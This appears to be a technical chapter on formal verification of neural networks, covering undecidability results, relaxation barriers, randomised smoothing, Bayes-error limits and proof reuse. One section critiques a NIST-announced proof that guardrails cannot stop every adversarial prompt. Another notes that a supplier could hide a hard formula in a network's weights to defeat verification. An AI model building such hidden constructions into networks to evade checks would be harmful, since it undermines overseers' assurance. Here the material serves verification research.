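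Graph neural networks process graphs, such as molecules or social networks, by repeatedly passing information between linked nodes. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2023), Sälzer and Lange proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some graph produces a given kind of output. The result applies to networks that classify whole graphs, when the graphs can be any size and their nodes have sufficiently rich labels.

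For networks that classify single nodes, the problem becomes decidable if the number of links per node is limited. After three rounds of passing information, for example, a node's result depends only on nodes at most three links away. If each node has at most four links, that is at most 53 nodes, including the node itself. A verifier can go through every possible arrangement of those nodes and treat each as an ordinary network.

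Transformers, the design behind language models, can read texts of varying length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) covers transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return a verdict. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder, whether it accepts at least one text, if texts can be of any length and the encoder's numbers can have any number of digits. Such proofs treat a text as a written record of a program's calculation. The encoder checks that each step follows from earlier ones and that the calculation ends. Deciding whether it accepts at least one text would therefore require deciding whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

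| Model | Size of the input | Numbers | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Fixed | Exact | Yes |
| Graph network that classifies graphs | Unlimited | Exact | No |
| Graph network that classifies nodes | Limited number of links per node | Exact | Yes |
| Transformer encoder | Unlimited | No fixed limit on digits | No |
| Transformer encoder | Unlimited | Fixed number of digits | Yes, in the cases studied |
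| Transformer encoder | Limited number of tokens | Any computable arithmetic | Yes |

The fifth row helps only in principle, because in some of the cases it covers the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which means that the time needed provably grows faster than any polynomial. In the last row, a program could try every text, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000}$ texts to try.

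Undecidability also implies that, for any fixed and reliable set of proof rules, some encoder accepts no text but the rules can't prove it. If the rules could prove every true statement of the form "this encoder accepts no text", one could search through all texts and all proofs in parallel and eventually find either an accepted text or a proof. This would decide, for every encoder, whether it accepts any text, which is impossible. There is no reason to expect training to produce an encoder for which the rules fail in this way.

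### The NIST proof

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The proof extends a theorem by Kurt Gödel about true statements that have no proof. It doesn't show that AI systems can't be verified, which would be a much broader result.

The argument appears in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. A policy blocks certain prompts, and there are infinitely many of these if prompts can be of any length. A checker examines proofs of statements about them. For a blocked prompt $x$ and a number $n$, consider the statement

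"Every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits."

There are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker accepts a proof of it for some blocked prompt. Then we can write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and outputs the prompt $x$ which that proof is about. This program consists of a fixed text plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write (20 bits for a million). If $n$ is large, the program is shorter than $n$ bits but outputs $x$, which contradicts the statement for $x$. A reliable checker can therefore never accept such a proof when $n$ is large.

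The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether $x$ is harmful or gets past the guardrails. The policy already blocks $x$. The theorem doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A system that refuses every prompt meets all the theorem's conditions, and no prompt evades it. A second theorem covers prompts of limited length, but in one of its two cases the statement that is supposed to be true but unprovable is false, so a reliable checker would reject it.

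A useful system can't refuse everything, and its guardrails may well always have gaps. The ambiguity of language and the long record of successful attacks, both of which Vassilev also discusses, are better evidence for this than the theorem. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, which is sensible with or without the theorem.

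The proof also doesn't concern verifying one fixed network, since it involves no weights, architecture or input region. Given enough time, a complete verifier will prove any true property stated with linear inequalities for a ReLU network.

### Why trained networks can be easier

A hardness theorem describes how hard the worst instances become as their size grows. A given trained network has a fixed size and may be very different from the worst case.

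In the network built from a 3-SAT formula, every clause neuron receives values from −2 to 1 over the input region, and every variable neuron receives values from −1/2 to 1/2. All $c + 2v$ hidden neurons are therefore unstable, which is the worst case for a verifier. In a trained network with a small input region, most neurons may be stable.

Verification is hard only because of the ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange point out that it takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Stable neurons act linearly on the inputs being checked, so a fixed limit on the number of unstable ones is enough, however large the network is.

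An instance can be easy even when many neurons are unstable. One aircraft network could have up to about $10^{51}$ regions, but the best verifiers settle all the standard instances because a single bound can cover a vast number of regions at once. Worst-case theorems can't reflect this, since the bounds are always useless for some weights.

Sälzer and Lange also note that practical networks easily meet the conditions under which verification is NP-hard. This is true of the networks' architectures. An ordinary architecture with one hidden layer can have weights that encode a difficult formula, but training won't necessarily find them. Predicting how often it does would require a theory of which weights training produces, and worst-case analysis makes no assumptions about that.

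But people can choose such weights on purpose. A supplier who didn't want a network to be verified could build a difficult formula into it and connect it so weakly that the network performs normally on test data. The worst case is therefore a real possibility for networks from an untrusted source.

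## Limits that belong to a method or to the data

A verifier can also fail on a network that is far from the worst case, because its method discards information that the proof needs. Another method may succeed on the same instance. Other failures come from the data. If inputs from different classes lie too close together, no network can label all of them both correctly and robustly, so no sound verifier can prove that a network does.

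### The convex relaxation barrier

In the two-neuron example, the output $y = h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 2, but the triangle relaxation allows 3, even if the verifier chooses the best slopes and solves the linear program exactly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a whole family of methods has a limit of this kind.

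A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Verifiers use convex regions because a program can quickly find the largest value of a linear function over them. Suppose a verifier encloses each ReLU in a convex region that depends only on that neuron's input $z$. The triangle is the smallest such region and lies inside every other, so no other gives a tighter bound. The best bound such a verifier can reach comes from using the triangle for every neuron, making every range as tight as this relaxation allows, and solving the final linear program exactly. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier, and it applies to intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and α-CROWN, however long α-CROWN searches for slopes.

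To try to avoid this limit, a verifier can keep the ReLUs exact and penalize each violation of the network's equations. Salman and colleagues also proved that even the best penalties give the same bound as the triangle relaxation.

To see how much this matters, they computed the best possible bound for real networks by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows three digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is the share of test images that the network mislabels, or might mislabel after a disturbance.

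| Training | Disturbance | Attack succeeds | Exact search | Best bound behind the barrier | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact search used mixed-integer programming with a one-hour limit, so it left some images undecided for the first two networks. It still shows that the adversarially trained network is vulnerable on at most 34.4 percent of images. The best relaxation leaves 61.6 percent unproved, so at least 27 points of that are due to the relaxation. Its extra computation had reduced the unproved share by only about ten points compared with the fast bound.

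The barrier hardly affects the certified network, because its training favored weights for which this kind of relaxation is accurate. But this training also causes errors on unaltered images, and a network trained in the same way for a disturbance of 0.3 mislabels 39 percent of them.

### Getting past the barrier

The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs between 0 and 1, shows what the triangle leaves out. A network can compute it as $x_2 + h$, where $h = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$. The triangle gives

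$$x_2 + h \le x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2} \le 1.5,$$

although the true maximum is 1. But $x_1$ is at most 1, so $h$ can't exceed $1 - x_2$ either, and adding this inequality lowers the bound to exactly 1. The triangle can't include it, because it involves $x_2$ and not just the difference $x_1 - x_2$ that the neuron receives.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops such inequalities for ReLUs in general. Each inequality still covers only one neuron, but it uses all the inputs to that neuron's layer. On a standard collection of networks, a fast algorithm based on these inequalities gave better bounds than any method subject to the barrier could.

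Cutting planes and semidefinite relaxations, both described earlier, escape the barrier by relating several neurons to one another.

Splitting into cases has probably recovered the most in practice, and it accounts for much of the winner's lead in proofs over SuperSimple in the 2026 competition. When Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on five image networks, the bound improved or stayed the same in 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the steps from a case to one of its subcases. The bound can get worse because the verifier chooses new slopes for each case, and the new relaxation may not fit inside the old one.

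### Why no convex relaxation is enough

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that relaxing more and more neurons together can't replace splitting for every network.

The hidden layer of the $|x|$ network is enough to show why. For $x$ between −1 and 1, its neurons are $h_1 = \max(x, 0)$ and $h_2 = \max(-x, 0)$. One of them is always zero, so the possible pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ form an L, with its corner at (0, 0) and its ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any convex region that contains the L also contains the point halfway between its ends, (1/2, 1/2). Now add a second hidden layer to compute

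$$\left|h_1 - \tfrac12\right| + \left|h_2 - \tfrac12\right|.$$

The output is never below 1/2, because the neuron that is zero contributes 1/2 by itself. But the formula gives 0 at (1/2, 1/2), so a verifier that relaxes one layer at a time can't prove any positive lower bound, even if it uses the tightest convex region for each layer.

Multiplying the output by a large enough number makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together doesn't solve the problem either. If a method treats any fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, as one block, inserting enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged can prevent any block from covering both halves of the calculation. Mao and colleagues proved similar results for S-shaped activations and formalised their proofs in Lean. A relaxation of the whole network would be exact, but finding it is as hard as solving the original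 verification problem.

Splitting the example at $x = 0$ removes the difficulty because each case then contains only one arm of the L, which is a straight line and therefore convex. In general, a whole-layer relaxation is exact once the possible values in each case form a convex region at every layer. This can happen while many neurons are still unstable, and Mao and colleagues give an example where whole-layer relaxation needs exponentially fewer cases than a common single-neuron method. But their comparison requires exact bounds, while a real verifier stops splitting once its bound is good enough. Relaxing whole layers also takes much more computation per case, so it may save little or no time overall.

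### What intervals can never prove

Interval bounds are the loosest, but certified training still relies on them heavily, in the hope of finding a network for which they are accurate. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that such a network can be impossible to find, even for only three points on a line.

The output should be negative at the points −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Ideally, each point's sign would hold for every input less than 1 away. The function $1 - |x|$ meets these conditions, and the $|x|$ network can compute it if we negate its output and add 1. The function's lowest value on the interval from $-r$ to $r$ is $1 - r$. Interval arithmetic assumes that both hidden neurons can equal $r$ at once and gives a lower bound of $1 - 2r$, so it can't prove that the output is positive when $r$ is 0.5 or more.

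Intervals can prove more for a steeper function. One example rises from −1 to 1 as $x$ goes from −1.05 to −0.95, stays at 1 until 0.95 and falls back to −1 by 1.05. A network can build each step from two nested ReLUs. Intervals are exact wherever the steps are flat, so the sign can now be proved up to $r = 0.95$. Steeper steps can extend the proof to any chosen radius below 1, but no single network works for every such radius.

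The output must change sign at −1 and at 1, so it is zero at both. Mirman and colleagues proved that when two inputs share an output, interval arithmetic on some smaller interval strictly between them computes a range that includes that output. Here, the true output is positive on that smaller interval, but the computed range contains zero. Roughly, the network can return to its earlier value only by adding a rising quantity to a falling one, and interval arithmetic treats both as if they could take their worst values at once.

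The paper presents this as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of image classifiers, but the explanation is weak because the impossibility appears only as the radius approaches half the distance between points with different labels. A stronger theorem covers smaller radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and such a network outputs exactly 1 and −1 at them. It can't have interval proofs of radius $r$ around all the points once there are $2/r + 5$ of them (rounding $2/r$ up), which is nine points for a radius of 0.5. A second hidden layer removes this limit because it makes the nested steps possible.

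### What tighter relaxations can express

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which functions can be represented by a network whose computed range is exact on every box of inputs. The table gives the answers for piecewise-linear functions. A function of one input is convex if its slope never decreases, as with $\lvert x\rvert$.

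| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | $\max(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No | No |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Whole layer together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failure on $\max(x_1, x_2)$ holds for every ReLU network that computes it, however large. Baader and colleagues proved this by considering a small region around a suitable point where $x_1 = x_2$. In that region, every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Merging all the switching neurons into a single $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ does not loosen the triangle relaxation. The merged network is the small one above, which has a gap.

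Yet evaluating this function at two corners of a box gives its exact range there, because the function increases in both inputs. When a network is known to be monotone, a verifier can bound its output without a relaxation.

Mao and colleagues claim that whole-layer relaxations have a further advantage because every piecewise-linear function can be computed by a network that these relaxations bound exactly. Their construction adds a few ReLUs that clip the output to its true range. This requires knowing that range in advance, so it isn't a practical way to verify a network. It also guarantees exact bounds only for one chosen region, where the same clipping makes even interval bounds exact. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is better evidence that relaxing a whole layer at once allows more.

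These impossibility results don't rule out good approximations. For any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true bounds, but finding an accurate one by training is difficult. Baader and colleagues note that training with intervals has consistently given better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though these ought to help by making more networks provable. One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the training objective harder to optimise. If so, better optimisation could raise certified accuracy without a new proof method.

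### Randomised smoothing

Another way to avoid the barrier is to change the classifier. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, a program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this combined procedure, not to the original network.

Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the winning label to a fraction $p$ of all noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. The procedure then returns the same label for every image within a Euclidean distance of

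$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction $p$ of a bell curve lies. For $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33. Moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The most fragile network would have a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and even then the winning label would keep more than half of the copies until the distance reached $r$.

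The method works for networks of any size or design because it only needs to run them. But the program has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each certified answer can take thousands of runs.

If every input value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee also weakens as the number of values grows. Changing all $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ moves the image a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so the guarantee holds only for $\varepsilon$ up to $r/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $r$ is about 0.58. Each value can then change by up to 2.7/255 in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but by only 0.4/255 in a VGG-16 image, which has 150,528.

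Changing the kind of noise won't fix this if the noise is still independent from value to value. Adding $\varepsilon$ to every value raises their average by $\varepsilon$, while the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Once $\varepsilon$ is several times larger than $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, a network that uses only the average could distinguish the two images despite the noise and label them differently. A certificate that treats the network as a black box has to allow for such a network.

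More noise increases $r$, but it also hides the image. Extra pixels do less harm when they only add resolution. Doubling the resolution in both directions doubles $\sqrt{n}$, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The network can therefore tolerate twice as large a $\sigma$, and the permitted change per pixel stays the same. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ disappears if the specification limits the Euclidean distance instead of the change per pixel.

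### When classes overlap

No method can prove a false property, and some combinations of accuracy and robustness are impossible for any classifier. Suppose inputs are single numbers and two classes are equally common. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 5 and class B from 4 to 9. A fifth of all inputs lie between 4 and 5, where both classes are equally likely, so any classifier mislabels half of them. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent is called the Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid.

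Now require the correct label to hold for every input within $\varepsilon$. An input that the classifier robustly labels A and one that it robustly labels B must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise some input between them would need both labels. Somewhere between 0 and 9 there is therefore a gap of $2\varepsilon$ with no robust inputs. Each unit of length holds at most a tenth of all correctly labelled inputs, so robust accuracy is at most

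$$\frac{9 - 2\varepsilon}{10}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the ceiling is 80 percent, and a boundary at 4.5 reaches it. A classifier that always outputs A gets 50 percent, so the formula holds up to $\varepsilon = 2$. A ceiling can exist even when the classes don't overlap, if they are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimated such ceilings for several datasets, including Moons (an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes). They spread each input evenly over its neighbourhood, which blurs the classes into one another, and then calculated how often the best classifier for the blurred data would be wrong or too close to a boundary.

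| Data | Disturbance | Estimated ceiling | Certified in their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | about 75% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.5% | 60.1% |

Certified accuracy has since moved closer to the CIFAR-10 ceiling. The standard-width network that Ladner and colleagues describe reaches 66.0 percent at the same disturbance. If it is robust on at least a quarter of the images on which α,β-CROWN timed out, its robust accuracy exceeds the estimated ceiling.

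The estimate is probably too low. The calculation counts blurred inputs instead of real ones, which can produce a ceiling where none exists. Suppose class A runs from 0 to 4 and class B from 5 to 9. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a classifier with its boundary at 4.5 labels essentially every input correctly and robustly, but Zhang and Sun's formula gives a ceiling of about 97 percent. For images, they also had to estimate each class's density in a space of 3,072 dimensions from a few tens of thousands of examples, which is very unreliable. And people can barely see a change of 2/255, so a classifier that matched human perception would presumably lose little accuracy to it.

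Zhang and Sun answer a related objection, that real classes are well separated, by noting that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This shows that some images are ambiguous, but a single dissenting annotator is enough for an image to count, so it doesn't show that a third of them limit accuracy. Zhang and Sun themselves put the Bayes error of the two image datasets at only 3 to 5 percent. Accuracy on real images surely has some ceiling, but nobody knows how high it is.

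Whatever limit the data set on robust accuracy, a better verifier, architecture or training method can't raise it. The limit applies equally to randomised smoothing, and only changing the task can raise it. Sharper images or another sensor might separate the classes, a smaller $\varepsilon$ would raise the limit, and a system that may hand uncertain cases to a person doesn't have to be robust on them.

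The specification could also require the label to hold for most nearby inputs instead of all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that class overlap still limits accuracy under this weaker requirement, but the limit is the same as for full robustness within a much smaller distance. If nine tenths of the neighbours must share the label in the one-dimensional example, an input can be as close as $0.8\varepsilon$ to the boundary, and the accuracy ceiling rises from 80 to 82 percent. The gain can be much larger with many input dimensions, because a random change seldom moves an input straight towards the boundary. An attacker can choose a change that does, so the weaker requirement is suitable for random faults but not for deliberate attacks.

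## When a proof can be reused

People rarely use a verifier for just one proof. After proving that changing one patch of an image doesn't change the label a network gives it, they check the next patch. Later they compress the network to fit a smaller chip, or retrain it from new random weights, and want the same guarantees for the new version. Starting each proof from scratch repeats a lot of work.

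Reusing a verdict, a proof or a proof strategy can save different amounts of work. A verdict is only the answer, "proved" or "violated". A proof is the record of bounds, splits and cases that supports the answer. A proof strategy is a procedure for building such a record, and someone has to run it again on the new weights.

| What changes | Verdict "proved" | Proof | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query gets narrower | Still holds | Still valid | Still works |
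| The query moves elsewhere | Doesn't carry over | Valid for the later layers | Still works |
| The weights change slightly | Doesn't carry over | A starting point, but the bounds need recomputing | Still works |
| A new training run | Doesn't carry over | Of little use | Gives a valid bound, which may be weak |

### Narrower and wider queries

A proof that a network keeps its label for an image under every change of up to 0.1 per pixel also covers every change of up to 0.05, so the verifier doesn't need to run again for the smaller bound. Counterexamples can be reused for larger bounds, so one within 0.05 of the image also refutes the property for 0.1.

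Reuse is harder when a wide query failed and a narrower one follows. The verifier may have ruled out thousands of cases before it found a counterexample or ran out of time. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) present a verifier that saves conflicts from those cases for later queries. A conflict is a combination of active and inactive neurons that can't occur in any counterexample. (NeuralSAT records the same kind of rule, but only within a single run.) The paper proves that a conflict stays valid when the input region or the set of forbidden outputs shrinks, provided that the network stays the same.

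In the two-neuron network from earlier, with inputs between −1 and 1, any counterexample to $y \le 2.5$ must have $h_2$ active. That remains true for any smaller box of inputs within that range, and for the weaker property $y \le 2.6$. It stops being true if the inputs can reach 2, because at (2, 2) $h_2$ is inactive and $y = 4$.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this reuse of conflicts to Marabou. At each new case, a solver for logic problems compares the neuron states already fixed with the old conflicts, and can close the case or fix the states of more neurons. They tested the method on three tasks that produce long series of related queries: finding the largest safe distance around an input, splitting a hard input region into parts, and finding a minimal set of input features that determines a prediction. It made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

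Some searches widen the query instead. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a search for features that don't affect a prediction, in which each query usually lets one more feature vary than the last. Conflicts found for an earlier query may not hold for a wider one, so the method saves only the list of cases in which the previous search ended and starts the next search from it. The verifier still has to bound every case again, but it skips the steps that produced the list.

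### Templates

Many queries overlap without one containing another. A 2×2 patch can go in 729 positions on a 28×28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and a proof for one position doesn't cover another. An attacker who may change any three pixels can choose from about 80 million sets.

Templates work because such queries often produce similar values at an inner layer. We cut the network $f$ after layer $k$ into a first part $f_1$ and a second part $f_2$, as in the piecewise verification described earlier. A template $T$ is a set of values at the cut for which the verifier has already proved that the output of $f_2$ satisfies the condition $P$.

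For a new input region $X$, the verifier computes a set $Q$ that contains everything $f_1$ can output on $X$. If $Q$ lies inside $T$, the verifier has already checked the second part for everything in $Q$, so the property holds and it can skip the remaining layers. The proof can be reused for any $X$ whose $Q$ lies inside $T$, as long as the weights after the cut and the condition $P$ stay the same.

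Current tools store a template as a box, because checking whether one box lies inside another takes only two comparisons per neuron. For the two-neuron network and the property $y \le 2.5$, one valid template lets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ range from 0 to 1.25. If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, then $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ at most 0.5, so the query fits in this template. If both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, then $h_1$ can reach 2 and the query doesn't fit, although the property holds there. A second template, with $h_1$ up to 2 and $h_2$ up to 0.5, covers both queries. No valid box lets both neurons reach 2, so widening the range for one neuron eventually requires narrowing it for the other.

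To build a template for an image, existing tools first search for the largest uniform change to the whole image that they can prove safe. They then take the box of values this change produces at layer $k$ and widen it as long as the later layers still pass verification. Repeating this with changes to only part of the image gives a more varied set of templates.

### How much time a template can save

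Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup. Suppose the network has $L$ layers that each take the same time to bound, and a fraction $\rho$ of queries fit a template at layer $k$. Then the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,(L-k)/L}.$$

The overhead $c$ is the time to build the templates, spread over all queries, plus the time to compare a query with each template. Both are fractions of the time one query takes without templates.

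For a network with seven layers, a template after the second layer and an overhead of 0.05, verification runs about 2.1 times as fast if 80 percent of queries fit the template. If only 5 percent fit, it runs slightly slower, at 0.99 times the original speed. The break-even point is 7 percent.

Placing the template deeper in the network makes a match more likely, but each match saves less time. After layer 6 of the same network, more than 35 percent of queries must match for reuse to save any time, and even if all of them do, the speedup is only a factor of 1.10.

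### Why some networks suit templates and others don't

A template has to be wide enough to contain many queries but precise enough for the proof to succeed in the later layers. Das and colleagues explain why these aims conflict in terms of unstable neurons, whose range includes both positive and negative values. Each neuron's range in a template is at least as wide as in any query the template contains, so a neuron that is unstable for any of those queries is also unstable for the template. If ten queries each make the same five neurons unstable, a template containing them has at least five unstable neurons. If each query makes a different five unstable, the template has at least 50, and the bounds on the later layers will probably be too loose to prove anything.

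To measure this, Das and colleagues count jointly stable neurons, those that are stable in at least a given share of the queries. If the count falls quickly as the required share rises, different queries have different unstable neurons, and one template is unlikely to work for all of them.

The researchers compared 12 networks, six for handwritten digits (MNIST) and six for CIFAR-10 photographs, all with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons. In each group, one network had ordinary training, one was trained on adversarial examples, and four were trained with methods designed to make robustness easier to prove: SABR, TAPS, CURE and a defence against patches. For each of 100 images per network, they generated 1,000 queries in which between 1 and 30 random pixels could vary, and checked how many fitted a single template at each layer. Results were similar for 2×2 patches and, on the digits,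 for small combined changes of rotation, contrast and brightness.

Hardly any queries fitted at the first layer, but more did at later layers. The training method made a large difference. At layer 2 of the digit networks, roughly 80 percent of queries fitted for TAPS but fewer than 60 percent for the patch defence. Rates were generally lower for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, in the early layers for digits and in every layer for CIFAR-10.

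Joint stability usually rose and fell with the share of queries that fitted, but not always. In the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary and adversarial training, most neurons were jointly stable but few queries fitted. Two queries can agree on which neurons are active while their ranges are far apart, so a box that covers both must be large. In the digit network trained with CURE, joint stability was poor when measured across nearly all queries, but 60 to 80 percent of queries still fitted from layer 2 onwards. Joint stability therefore explains many failures well but predicts success less reliably.

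### FastCert

Earlier tools put templates at layers their developers picked by hand. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, chooses layers separately for each image. It tries one, two or four templates at each promising layer on a sample of 200 queries and measures how many queries fit. It keeps a layer only if the formula predicts a gain. If no layer qualifies, verification runs without templates. FastCert doesn't use joint stability to choose layers because it can measure the match rate directly.

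The main test used 750,000 queries per network, 75,000 for each of ten images. The queries came from Calzone and CoVerD, two tools for proving that no change to three pixels can alter an image's label. If no change to a set of 100 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any three of them can either, so these tools verify large sets of pixels, chosen so that every group of three is in at least one set. This makes the queries much more varied than those in earlier tests of templates.

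There were again 12 networks, this time with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. Das and colleagues left out networks trained with SABR and TAPS because their verifier could prove too few of these queries on them, and templates can't help where there is no proof to reuse. The table shows results for six of the networks, using queries from Calzone and bounds computed with zonotopes. "Fixed" means one template at each of layers 2 and 3. Speedups are relative to verification without templates.

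| Network | Queries that fit, fixed | Queries that fit, FastCert | Speedup, fixed | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch defence (large) | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Digits, ordinary training | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, patch defence (large) | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
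| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the third row, the share of queries that fitted a template depended on the layer. Almost none fitted at layers 2 and 3, but nearly 89 percent fitted at the deeper layers where FastCert put its templates. The gain was still modest, presumably because deeper layers leave less computation to skip.

Testing the 12 networks with two sources of queries and two bounding methods gave 48 settings. FastCert was faster than fixed templates in 46, tied in one and was slightly slower in one. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as fixed templates, which saved seven hours in total. Based on the published figures, FastCert averaged about 1.24 times the speed of verification without templates, and fixed templates averaged about 1.09 times.

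Fixed templates slowed verification in 19 of the 48 settings, by 10.1 percent on average and 14 percent at worst. FastCert slowed it in seven, by 1.6 percent on average and 4 percent at worst. For many networks, FastCert helps mainly by leaving templates out when they would slow verification.

These gains are much smaller than the best earlier result for templates on a single network, a factor of 2.9 according to Das and colleagues. In their experiments, they also reuse proofs only among queries about the same image, and only with verifiers that never split a query into cases. They leave reuse across images to future work.

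### Altered copies of a network

Even a small update to a network's weights invalidates its verification result. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* describes the problem for self-driving cars, whose developers keep fine-tuning the perception network and finding inputs outside the region they verified. Either change can invalidate an earlier safety result.

The two-neuron network shows how much of a proof survives. The proof of $y \le 2.5$ by splitting took five bounds and ended in three cases. Suppose an update changes the output from $h_1 + h_2$ to $1.1h_1 + h_2$. The same three cases still cover every input, because each neuron is still either active or inactive. Their bounds have changed, though, and the verifier has to compute them again:

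| Case | Old bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ inactive | 2 | 2 |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | 2 | 2.2 |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ active | 2 | 2.2 |

All three are below 2.5, which proves the property for the new network using three bounds instead of five. If the update had raised the weight to 1.3, the second case would have reached 2.6, and running the network at (1, 1) would have confirmed a counterexample.

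*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses an old proof after a network's weights change. IVAN starts from the final cases of the old proof, bounds the network's output in each case using the new weights, and splits a case further if its bound is too loose. Because it checks every case with the new weights, a bad starting point can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

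IVAN also uses the old proof to identify which splits were useful. In the paper's example, verifying the updated network from scratch requires computing nine bounds, while starting from the old cases requires five. IVAN reduces this to three by removing an old split that barely improved the bound and keeping one of the two branches below it. For any further splits, it prioritises neurons whose splits worked well in the old proof.

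On image classifiers with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on average as the same verifier starting afresh. On the aircraft networks it was 3.8 times as fast. The largest gain was on a hard instance whose solving time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, because IVAN cut the search tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy instances became slightly slower, but they take so little time that this hardly matters. The comparison used verifiers that are several years old, so it doesn't show how much a current GPU verifier would gain.

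The speedup from reusing a proof shrinks as the new network differs more from the original. Rounding the weights to 16 bits changes them less than rounding to 8 bits, and it gave a larger speedup for every image network. For the simplest one, the speedup was 4.4 times at 16 bits and 2.0 times at 8 bits. Ugare and colleagues then tested random changes to every weight.

| Network | Change of 2% | Change of 5% | Change of 10% |
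|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 10 percent, four of the five networks took longer with the old proof than without it.

For changes to the last layer alone, one can say in advance how much the old cases will tolerate. Suppose the old proof left a margin $m$ between its worst bound and the limit, and the values entering the last layer, seen as a list of numbers, never have a length above $\eta$. Changing the last layer's weights by an amount of size $\delta$ moves a single output by at most $\delta\eta$, so the old cases are still enough if

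$$\delta \le \frac{m}{\eta}.$$

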